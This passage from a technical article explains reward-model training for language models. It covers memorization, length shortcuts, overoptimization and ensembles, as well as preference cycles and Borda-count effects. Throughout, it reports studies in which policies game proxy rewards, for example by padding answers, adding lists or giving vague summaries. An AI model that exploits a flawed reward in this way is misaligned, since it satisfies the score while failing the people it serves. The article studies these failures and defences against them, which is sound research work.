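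The team drew 25 subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. All of a person's pairs stayed together, so a model couldn't learn someone's taste from one pair and apply it to another that was supposed to be unseen. The measure is called counterfactual memorization:

memorization = average probability given to the preferred response when the pair is in training − the same average when it is not.

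If the models give the right answer a probability of 0.95 after training on a pair and 0.93 without it, memorization is 0.02, and the models can predict the pair from the other data. If the probability without the pair is 0.40, memorization is 0.55, and the models get the pair right only because they were trained on it.

The reward models used a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and were deliberately trained for too long, at three epochs. Held-out accuracy was best after one epoch, at 65% for PRISM and 72% for COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, which would be expected if the models had memorized the pairs. Even so, most pairs had high probabilities whether or not the models had trained on them, and strongly memorized pairs were rare.

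To see which pairs the models memorized, the team described each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request, and added information about the people and models involved. A second, smaller model predicted memorization from the differences between the two responses. It explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in COMMUNITY.

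The first of Verhoeven and colleagues' three conclusions is that reward models memorize easy pairs. When people strongly preferred one response, the models became very confident about that pair after training on it, but they were hardly better than usual at predicting unseen pairs of the same kind. Widening the score gap in clear-cut pairs is a safe way to lower the training loss, but it does little to improve predictions on new pairs.

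The training loss may partly explain this finding for PRISM, because it included a margin for strong preferences, as Llama 2's did. The same pattern appeared for COMMUNITY, where the loss had no such margin, but the team had to estimate preference strength there from cases where several people judged the same answers. Verhoeven and colleagues think an ideal reward model would memorize hard and controversial pairs instead. This is debatable, since one person's answer to a question that divides people may just be noise.

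The reward models also learned incidental details of how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as people did, so they could do well by recognizing a model's style without judging the answer, but they had to memorize the cases where a usually weaker model won. In COMMUNITY, people with at most a secondary education stood out because the reward models predicted their choices poorly unless trained on those choices. The team found no difference in these people's English or topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the reward models may have been responding to that.

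The InstructGPT team had found less of a problem with new people. It trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, and accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the new one. But those contractors had all passed the same screening test, while PRISM and COMMUNITY were designed to include people who differ.

The third conclusion is that reward models relied on simple cues. They tended to prefer longer, more complex responses and those that complied with the request. In PRISM, length and complexity influenced predictions more than twice as much for unseen pairs as for training pairs. The models had learned "longer is better" as a general rule and memorized the exceptions. The preferred answers in the most memorized PRISM pairs were often brief, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal.

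Results from a 3-billion-parameter model correlated strongly with the main results. The larger model memorized slightly more and was not much better on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues don't claim that this holds above 10 billion parameters. They also note that estimates from five held-out runs per pair are noisy, and that their analysis finds associations, not causes. Most teams stop after one epoch, when memorization has had less time to build up. But the study adjusted only about 2% of each model's parameters, which earlier work suggests reduces memorization compared with full training.

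### Shortcuts can survive more data

Researchers call a rule such as "longer is better" a shortcut. Unlike a memorized pair, a shortcut predicts preferences in held-out comparisons from the same source, so the usual test for overfitting doesn't detect it. The length rule fails only when a policy starts to pad its answers or a question needs a one-word answer.

Overfitting depends on how a model computes its reward as well as on its data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of computing a reward from the same language model, with the same data and the same loss. An explicit reward model uses the standard layer that turns the hidden state into a score. An implicit one bases its reward on how much more likely the response has become since training began. The implicit models were usually less accurate than the explicit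 ones on paraphrased or translated test responses. Training an implicit model to reward a response makes those exact words more likely, but this may not raise the reward for a paraphrase and may even lower it. On mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds of model, the implicit ones did as well or better, so both designs rely on some shortcuts.

Engineers often correct for length directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes an existing reward model's score and subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests adding such a penalty if the correlation between length and score exceeds 0.3. This can work for length because everybody knows to look for it, but nobody would think to penalize an answer for sounding like the second recruitment wave.

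### Separating the causes

In the three-option example, the error comes from sparse coverage and label noise together. Without label noise, option 1 would always win its one comparison with option 3, so the fitted gap would at least have the right sign. If there were 1,000 comparisons of options 1 and 3, option 1 would win about 73% of them, and the fitted gap would be close to the true one despite the noise. Repeated epochs make the error worse because they let the model fit the rare, noisy labels.

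A larger experiment supports the view that noise alone is manageable. Aouad and colleagues replaced their noiseless labels with random Bradley-Terry ones, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The useful KL budget and the best gold score still grew with the amount of data roughly as their theory predicts, though the fit was slightly looser. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

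A reward model can learn a shortcut even from plentiful, noise-free data. If the better answer is also the longer one in every pair, a model that rewards length will fit a million perfect labels as well as one that rewards quality. More data of the same kind won't help, nor will stopping after one epoch. The training data needs to include pairs in which the better answer isn't the longer one.

### Would several outputs overfit less?

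Suppose a reward model scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately but is trained only on overall comparisons, using the sum of the two scores. The loss depends only on the sum, so scores of 3 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2. The data therefore don't determine the individual scores, and the sum can overfit just as a single score would.

Now suppose that annotators compare each pair on five separate aspects. Let all five have the true scores of the three-option example, and let the labels be independent. Option 3 now comes out ahead of option 1 overall only if it wins at least three of the five labels, which happens about 12% of the time instead of 27%. This improvement comes from the extra labels, since a single-value model trained on the same five labels would also put option 3 first about 12% of the time. The five-output model makes poorer use of those labels. The single-value model's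 gap would stay finite unless all five labels agreed, which has a chance of about 21%. In the five-output model, each output has only one label for that pair, so all five gaps grow without limit.

This example understates how much separate scores can help, because real aspects differ and their labels can record reasons that overall labels leave out. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models, which are not trained on those reasons, tend to learn surface features instead. A label for correctness can reduce this problem, and joint training on aspect scores might improve the features that all the outputs share. But if every correct answer in the data is also the longer one, the correctness score will learn to reward length too.

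So a reward model with several outputs should overfit in much the same way when its data are equally sparse. This seems to hold in practice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward functions to represent people who disagree, but still trains for only one epoch because preference datasets are small compared with what the model can store.

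## Whether an ensemble of reward models helps

An ensemble of reward models is meant to stop a policy from exploiting any one model's mistakes. This can work only if the other models don't make the same mistakes.

### How a policy finds a reward model's errors

A policy can exploit a reward model without understanding it. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's responses to some prompt is gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores at 5, while it correctly scores all the others at 0. Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal this error, because the gibberish would appear in only about one pair in 500. But the best policy multiplies each probability by e^(score/β), so the gibberish grows from 0.1% of responses to about 13% with β = 1 and to 96% with β = 0.5. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. Ten draws include the gibberish about 1% of the time, but a thousand draws include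 it 63% of the time, and the sampler picks it whenever it appears.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive a general rule in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* for how much gold reward a policy loses by training on a proxy. The loss depends on e^(error/β), so it grows exponentially as errors get larger or the KL penalty (β) gets weaker. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that superficial signs of quality come to dominate the score far from the reward model's training data.

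The gold-score curve that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n in 2022 has a counterpart for reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d).

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It returns to its starting value when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, compared with four times under best-of-n.

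Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when the team compared them at equal proxy scores, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. Monteiro Paes and colleagues similarly found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO fell well short.

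Under reinforcement learning, larger proxies had about the same constant a but a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it further out. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that all of them improved with more data.

A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

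The problem persists even in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to such policies, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward. The curve's error is half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d.

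### Three ways to combine five scores

Averaging reward models is an old idea. Christiano and colleagues did it in 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, when they trained simulated robots and Atari players on human comparisons. Coste and colleagues brought the idea to overoptimization in language models with *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* in 2023. They tested three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_k of k reward models:

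- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_k
- Variance-penalized: mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the constant λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the rules to two responses, with λ = 0.5. All five models agree about response A. Four of them give response B a mediocre score, but the fifth scores it too high because of a flaw in that model.

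| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

B scores higher under the mean, and A scores higher under the other two rules. The mean offers some protection, because A would score higher under it if the fifth score for B were below 3.6. But heavy optimization pushes a policy toward exactly the responses that raise one model's score as high as possible.

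The worst-case rule is cautious, so it can rank a good response too low when a single model underrates it. Suppose four models correctly give a third response 2.0 and one wrongly gives it 0.9. The worst-case rule ranks this response below A, while the mean and the variance-penalized rule rank it above A.

Bradley-Terry scores also have no fixed zero point, which is a problem for the worst-case rule. If one member scored every response to this prompt ten points lower than the others did, its score would always be the lowest, and the other four would have no effect on the worst-case score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

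### Results with a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used Gao's design with public models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses, and the main proxies had 44 million parameters. In half of the experiments, the team also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time.

Each ensemble had five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the new last layer and the order of the training data. All five used the same pretrained model and the same flipped labels.

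In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it (the abstract gives 70%). The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no overoptimization, while the mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no fixed zero point. The team also reports how often the ensemble's chosen response had a higher gold score than a single model's choice. With noisy labels, this was about 58% of the time for all three rules, a more modest advantage. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, it rose to 72–74% for the mean and variance-penalized rules.

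Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. With the smaller penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed stable even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of the usual 3,000.

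The variance penalty may work because it steers the policy away from responses that only some of the reward models overrate. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when variance was penalized. Four or five models were enough to get most of the benefit, and the exact value of λ mattered little.

All these reward models trained for five epochs, although the InstructGPT team saw clear overfitting after one. The single models may therefore have been unnecessarily poor, especially with a quarter of the labels wrong. Models trained from different seeds fit the wrong labels slightly differently, so combining five of them could reduce the effect of this overfitting. Stopping after one epoch might also reduce it and would take far less compute than training five models, but Coste and colleagues don't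 report that comparison.

The extra epochs may not have mattered much. When Gao and colleagues trained a proxy for four epochs instead of one, the gold score didn't change, while one epoch on four times as much data improved it substantially. But their labels contained no noise, so the proxy had no false labels to memorize. The ensemble results are good evidence that combining models makes a reward harder to exploit, but they are not evidence that it works better than ordinary precautions against overfitting.

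### When all the members make the same mistake

Suppose the five models also score a response C, a padded list that deserves 0.4, and all five give it 2.0. The mean and the lowest score are both 2.0, and the variance is zero. C beats A under every rule, and there is no disagreement between the models to indicate the error.

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested how often this happens, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They suspected that ensemble members built on the same pretrained model would share too many errors, so they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they saw. For each task, the team then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, for a total of 25 at each size.

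On held-out comparisons, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when scoring 16 candidate responses, two models with different pretraining ranked different ones first more than half the time. Training a policy against one model increased this disagreement. Models that shared its pretraining tended to overrate the responses it scored highly, while models with different pretraining gave them lower scores.

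An ensemble whose members share a pretrained model, like those Coste and colleagues built, is less diverse than it could be. The Google team compared five-member ensembles of this kind with five-member ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. They used best-of-n to choose summaries and a larger reward model to judge them. The chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that didn't. Under reinforcement learning, policies trained with separately pretrained ensembles were also the least likely to overoptimize, though it still happened with the smallest models.

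Yet even these ensembles failed in ways that are easy to see:

- For the assistant, about 8% of the answers in the preference data contained lists, and this was true of preferred and rejected answers alike. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of matching text between a summary and its source. In the preference data, people favored longer summaries only slightly.
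- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded the same features, so combining them didn't help. One of those features was the use of lists, even though annotators had shown no overall preference for lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest an explanation from earlier work on ensembles. Members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, and an ensemble's uncertainty is fairly reliable there. Far from the training data, the members can all extend a rule such as "longer is better" in the same way. Heavy optimization moves the policy into this region, where the members' agreement matters most and is least trustworthy.

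The size of the problem depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of c, the average of n models has an error variance of

c + (1 − c)/n.

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.2 times that of a single model. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.6 times, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5 times.

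Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related result for policies. If the n members of an ensemble are independent draws from some training process, a policy trained on their average approaches the policy that the process's average reward would produce, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That is the policy the gold reward would produce if the average reward equals the gold reward, but if every training run tends to overrate lists, it is one optimized for lists. The guarantee is also loose under heavy optimization, when β is small. For scores between −2 and 2, the upper limit on one factor in the bound is about 55 when β = 1 and exceeds 10^18 when β = 0.1.

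### Fresh labels

If the problem is that the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, one could collect new comparisons of the policy's current responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of k rounds of this, assuming that a and b stay the same and each round covers an equal share of the distance d. The final gold score then rises by b × d × log k. Two rounds would add 0.69 × b × d and four would add 1.39 × b × d, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

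Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model as the annotator. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round it stayed positive, but most methods improved little after the third, and none eliminated overoptimization.

Their experiment also tests an ensemble. Each round added a reward model trained on responses from a different stage of the policy. Averaging all of these models did about as well as using only the latest one, while training a single new model on the pooled comparisons from every round did clearly better. With larger reward models (160 million parameters instead of 70 million), the ensemble's average and worst-case scores came close to the pooled model by the fourth round, so the advantage of pooling may shrink with scale, although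 all of these models were tiny by current standards.

Restarting the policy from the imitation stage in every round gave the best results. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, so a better reward model doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has learned to exploit a worse one.

### Uncertainty inside one model

Five reward models also take about five times as much computation to run as one. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the uncertainty into a single model instead. Their model converts the hidden state into a list of non-negative factors and represents the strength of each as a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Each factor also has a weight that is the same for all responses. Training pulls most of the strengths and weights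 towards zero, which is meant to remove incidental features such as length. The reward is still one number, the sum of each factor's strength multiplied by its weight.

With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble and 68.8% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But with a newer Gemma model, the ensemble did better on a set of reasoning questions, scoring 82.8% to this method's 79.9%.

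In another test, where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the new one. This matters because ensemble members tend to share errors like a preference for length. In a best-of-n test, the new model's scores also continued to track a gold reward as optimization increased, while the ordinary model's did not.

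The evidence that the ensemble trains better policies is weaker. For one of two policies, Duan and colleagues list an average benchmark score of 55.7 before training and 62.3 after. But the eight scores they give for the policy before training average 62.1, so the gain is only about 0.2 points. For the other policy, the same check reduces the gain from 12.2 points to 7.5, and about two-thirds of the remaining gain comes from a single trivia test. In a small blind test with 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained policy's answer 51% of the time on average and the original policy's answer 31% of the time.

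### A robustness test from June 2026

Current reward models still have many exploitable errors. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and one that contains a specific exploit. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers, a language model rewrote each one with a flaw, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat, and law students then reviewed the pairs. The flawed versions kept the length and structure of the sound answers, so simply penalizing length would not help much.

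Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters preferred the sound response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models did not always score higher. The largest scored 79.9%, below models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues tested the models one at a time, but their results by category suggest what an ensemble might fix. In one category of answers with fake or unsupported authority, the models scored from 34% to 98%, with six of the eight above 80%, so combining them could well help. In one category of broken reasoning, they scored only 46% to 79%, with an average of about 62%. If five models each got 62% of these pairs right and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would get about 72% right. If they all failed on the same pairs, the vote would still get 62%. We can't tell from the published rates how much the models' mistakes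 overlap.

The team's own remedy used examples of the exploits. For each model, they took pairs on which it had preferred the flawed answer and found the direction in which its hidden state differed between the two answers. They then removed that direction from the weights of the last layer. This raised the share of correct choices by 21.1 percentage points in the categories they targeted. The method needs no further training, but someone must first identify the exploit.

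### What more members cannot add

Training more models on the same comparisons gives better estimates from those comparisons, but no new information about what people want. Aouad and colleagues propose a theory that limits how much a policy can gain from a given set of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in their model a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve, the best of 600,000 is at most about 5.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 60,000 at most about 4.7. This limit applies however one uses the comparisons, including to train an ensemble of any size. The model makes the strong simplifying assumption that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalize. Ensemble members that were pretrained separately may also generalize in usefully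 different ways. But the limit helps explain why Wolf and colleagues got better results from pooling new comparisons than from averaging old reward models.

An ensemble therefore helps a lot with independent errors, such as those from an unlucky seed. It helps little with errors from the data or a shared pretrained model, and it can't measure an aspect that the labels leave out. Suppose annotators compared answers only for helpfulness. Five reward models that learned perfectly from these labels would all give a high score to clear instructions for making a weapon. Their scores would agree and would be correct estimates of helpfulness. Somebody would have to collect labels for harm, either to train a separate score or to improve the existing one.

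## When no single score can represent the preferences

An ensemble can improve the estimate of a response's overall quality, but this assumes that one number per response can account for people's choices. Sometimes no such number exists, because people weigh the aspects they care about differently from one comparison to the next. If they weigh those aspects consistently, a single score can represent their preferences even when they care about many aspects.

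### What a single score can absorb

Suppose people judge answers for correctness, clarity and brevity, and always give these weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The weighted sum gives each answer a single score, and the difference between two answers' scores determines the preference between them. A single score would work as well for ten aspects as for three. The weights can also change from prompt to prompt, since the reward model takes the prompt as input.

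A single score can fail to represent preferences when the weight a reader gives to each aspect of an answer depends on which two answers are being compared. A reader who spots an obvious error in one answer may decide on correctness, but decide on tone when the errors in both answers are hard to find. A reward model scores each answer alone, so it can't adjust the weights based on the other answer.

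Labels can also depend on things that aren't inputs to the reward model, such as who the rater was or what instructions they had. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these things "hidden context".

### A cycle that no score fits

Take three responses to one prompt, with these scores:

| Response | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
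| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a rater compares three responses, A, B and C, two at a time. For each comparison, the rater picks correctness, clarity or brevity at random and chooses the response that scores higher on it. A scores higher than B on correctness and brevity, B scores higher than C on correctness and clarity, and C scores higher than A on clarity and brevity. The rater therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. No single score per response can represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

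The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B, but it would worsen the one for C against A by slightly more. The average loss is 0.693, and more data can't lower it to the 0.637 that a model would get by predicting 67% for the usual winner of each pair.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a general test for whether a score exists. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the chance that one response wins divided by the chance that it loses. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds equal the difference between the two scores, so around any cycle they must cancel:

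(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

In the example, each of the three log odds is log 2, or 0.69, and they add up to 2.08. Xing also proves the converse, that if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle, a set of scores fits them exactly. If A's score is set to zero, the score of any other response is the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from A to that response, and every such chain gives the same sum.

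Preferences can fail this test even when the majorities don't form a cycle. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time. If A beats C only 73% of the time, no scores fit all three rates, although the order A, B, C is still right. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the same distinction for comparisons in general, noting that preferences can have a cyclic component and still put the options in a consistent order.

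Such a mismatch can still rank the wrong response first. In Xing's theory, the log odds depend on the true difference in quality multiplied by how much attention the rater gives it. In a version of Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Raters easily see C's flaws when comparing it with B, so B wins 73% of those comparisons. A's advantages take careful reading to notice, so A beats B and C each only 55% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet the best-fitting scores are 0.63 for B, 0.52 for A and 0 for C. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer the second-best response.

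Xing also proves that comparisons alone can't separate quality from attention. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that most raters missed.

### How one score ranks a divided group

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one score to mixed preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random and a separate adjustable score for each response.

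The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the number of wins the model predicts for each response matches the number it actually gets, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must follow the order of actual wins. (The proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

This can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

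| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average win rate. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time. B actually beats A 40% of the time.

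B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. The stranger result is that A would come out ahead of B if C were left out of the data. C might be only a slightly worse draft of B, yet including it changes whether the policy learns to write A or B.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely put B last, B's average would drop to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way.

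Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the 80% of users with high incomes each lose one point of usefulness from reading about it, while the other 20% each gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. The team proves that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

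Ordinary noise is much less of a problem, because the learned order generally matches the order of average benefits when the hidden influences add the same kind of random error to every response. Disagreement causes trouble when it favors some responses over others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained ordinary reward models on each set and on both together. The combined model's training data didn't indicate whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model give harmful help. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7% and the combined model in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was about as accurate as guessing when judging helpfulness, at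 49.5% against 68.2% for the combined model.

Their remedy is a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wide if raters judged the response by different standards. The team then ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the range (the 1st percentile). With the better of two versions of the model, the rate of ranking the harmful answer higher fell to 13.4%. When the same model ranked responses by its usual estimate, the rate was 32.1%, worse than the ordinary combined model's. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either ranking. The benefit came from scoring disputed responses cautiously, and the ranking still used one number for each response.

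Pairwise comparisons often can't reveal that a group is divided. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everybody were indifferent. If each person makes one anonymous comparison, more data won't help distinguish these cases. Full rankings would, because the divided raters would always put B in the middle. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a more general result by Qin and colleagues that identifying hidden types of raters requires rankings of at least three responses.

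### The cost of noticing more differences

A reward model can only give two responses different scores if its hidden state distinguishes them. A more detailed hidden state can distinguish more responses, but Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that it also reveals more preference conflicts that a single score can't settle.

They start from the excess loss, the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest loss possible for someone who knew every preference rate. This gap is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The second, which they call the agreement cost, comes from forcing the remaining preferences into one score.

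In the cycle above, the excess loss is 0.693 − 0.637, or about 0.057. If the hidden state doesn't distinguish A, B and C, all of this is lost information. If it does, no information is lost, but the best prediction is still 50%, so the entire 0.057 is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues proved that as the representation becomes more detailed, the lost information can't increase, but a lower bound on the agreement cost can't decrease. They also measured both quantities on simulated data and on human ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

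A better language model won't remove the error that comes from a real conflict between raters, but this isn't a reason to give reward models less detailed representations. A reward model can give the extra detail no weight, so a more detailed representation can't raise its best possible loss. If the total loss rises, the likely cause is how the scores were fitted or limited.

### Modeling the pair directly

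A model can also compare two responses directly, without assigning one or more scores to each. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first response to the second. Such a model can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its predictions don't have to agree with any set of scores.

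Training then needs a new goal, because a cycle has no best response. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins on average at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle above, a policy that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote C. The equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time, so it wins half of its comparisons on average against any policy.

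Training works roughly as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. An opponent, which is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model in the main version, writes another.
3. The pairwise model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the policy's response.
4. Training makes the response more likely if this chance is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

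The policy still learns from one number per response, but this number depends on the opponent and so changes during training.

Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium can reflect a diverse population better than a policy that only maximizes a single score. In their example, the combined preferences of three types of rater form a cycle. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, one response gets a slightly higher Bradley-Terry score than the others, and the score-maximizing policy always writes it. If the shares change to 36%, 32% and 32%, that policy always writes a different response. In both cases, the equilibrium chooses each response about a third of the time.

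The contrast is weaker once training includes the usual KL penalty. In the 30/35/35 case, the three scores lie within about 0.07 of each other. With β = 1 and a starting model that writes each response equally often, the best policy would write them 34%, 33% and 32% of the time. An equilibrium policy doesn't always protect minorities either. With the 60/40 raters from the Borda example, it always writes A, which 40% of raters like least.

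Training with a pairwise reward model requires two responses and an opponent at each step. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses takes 1,000 runs of an ordinary reward model, but comparing every pair takes 499,500 runs of a pairwise one. If the comparisons form a cycle, someone still has to decide how to pick a winner. A pairwise model's output can also change when the two responses swap places.

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Their best version beat ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time, but versions with other settings of the opponent mixture won only 28% to 56% of the time. They say the experiment doesn't show which approach is better, partly because the two methods used different models of preference.

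Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, reduce the cost of comparing many responses. Their model reads each response once and turns it into a set of arrows, each in its own plane. With one plane, the log odds that response i beats response j are

length of i × length of j × sine of the angle from i to j.

Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the two-in-three cycle. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of their comparison. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each arrow has the coordinates (score, 1). With enough planes, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, and comparing 1,000 responses still takes only 1,000 runs of the language model, plus a little arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry models did no better than guessing.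 However, they built these cycles from ratings of separate aspects.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this model with three planes to train a policy. For each prompt, the policy generates eight responses. The method compares each response with the other seven in every plane and averages the results for that plane. It then rescales the averages so that no plane dominates and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. A monitor lowers a plane's weight if the differences between responses start to concentrate there.

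GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to reference answers 56.51% of the time when the model was trained with the new method, compared with 41.92% for similar training with a Bradley-Terry reward. Both figures are corrected for answer length.

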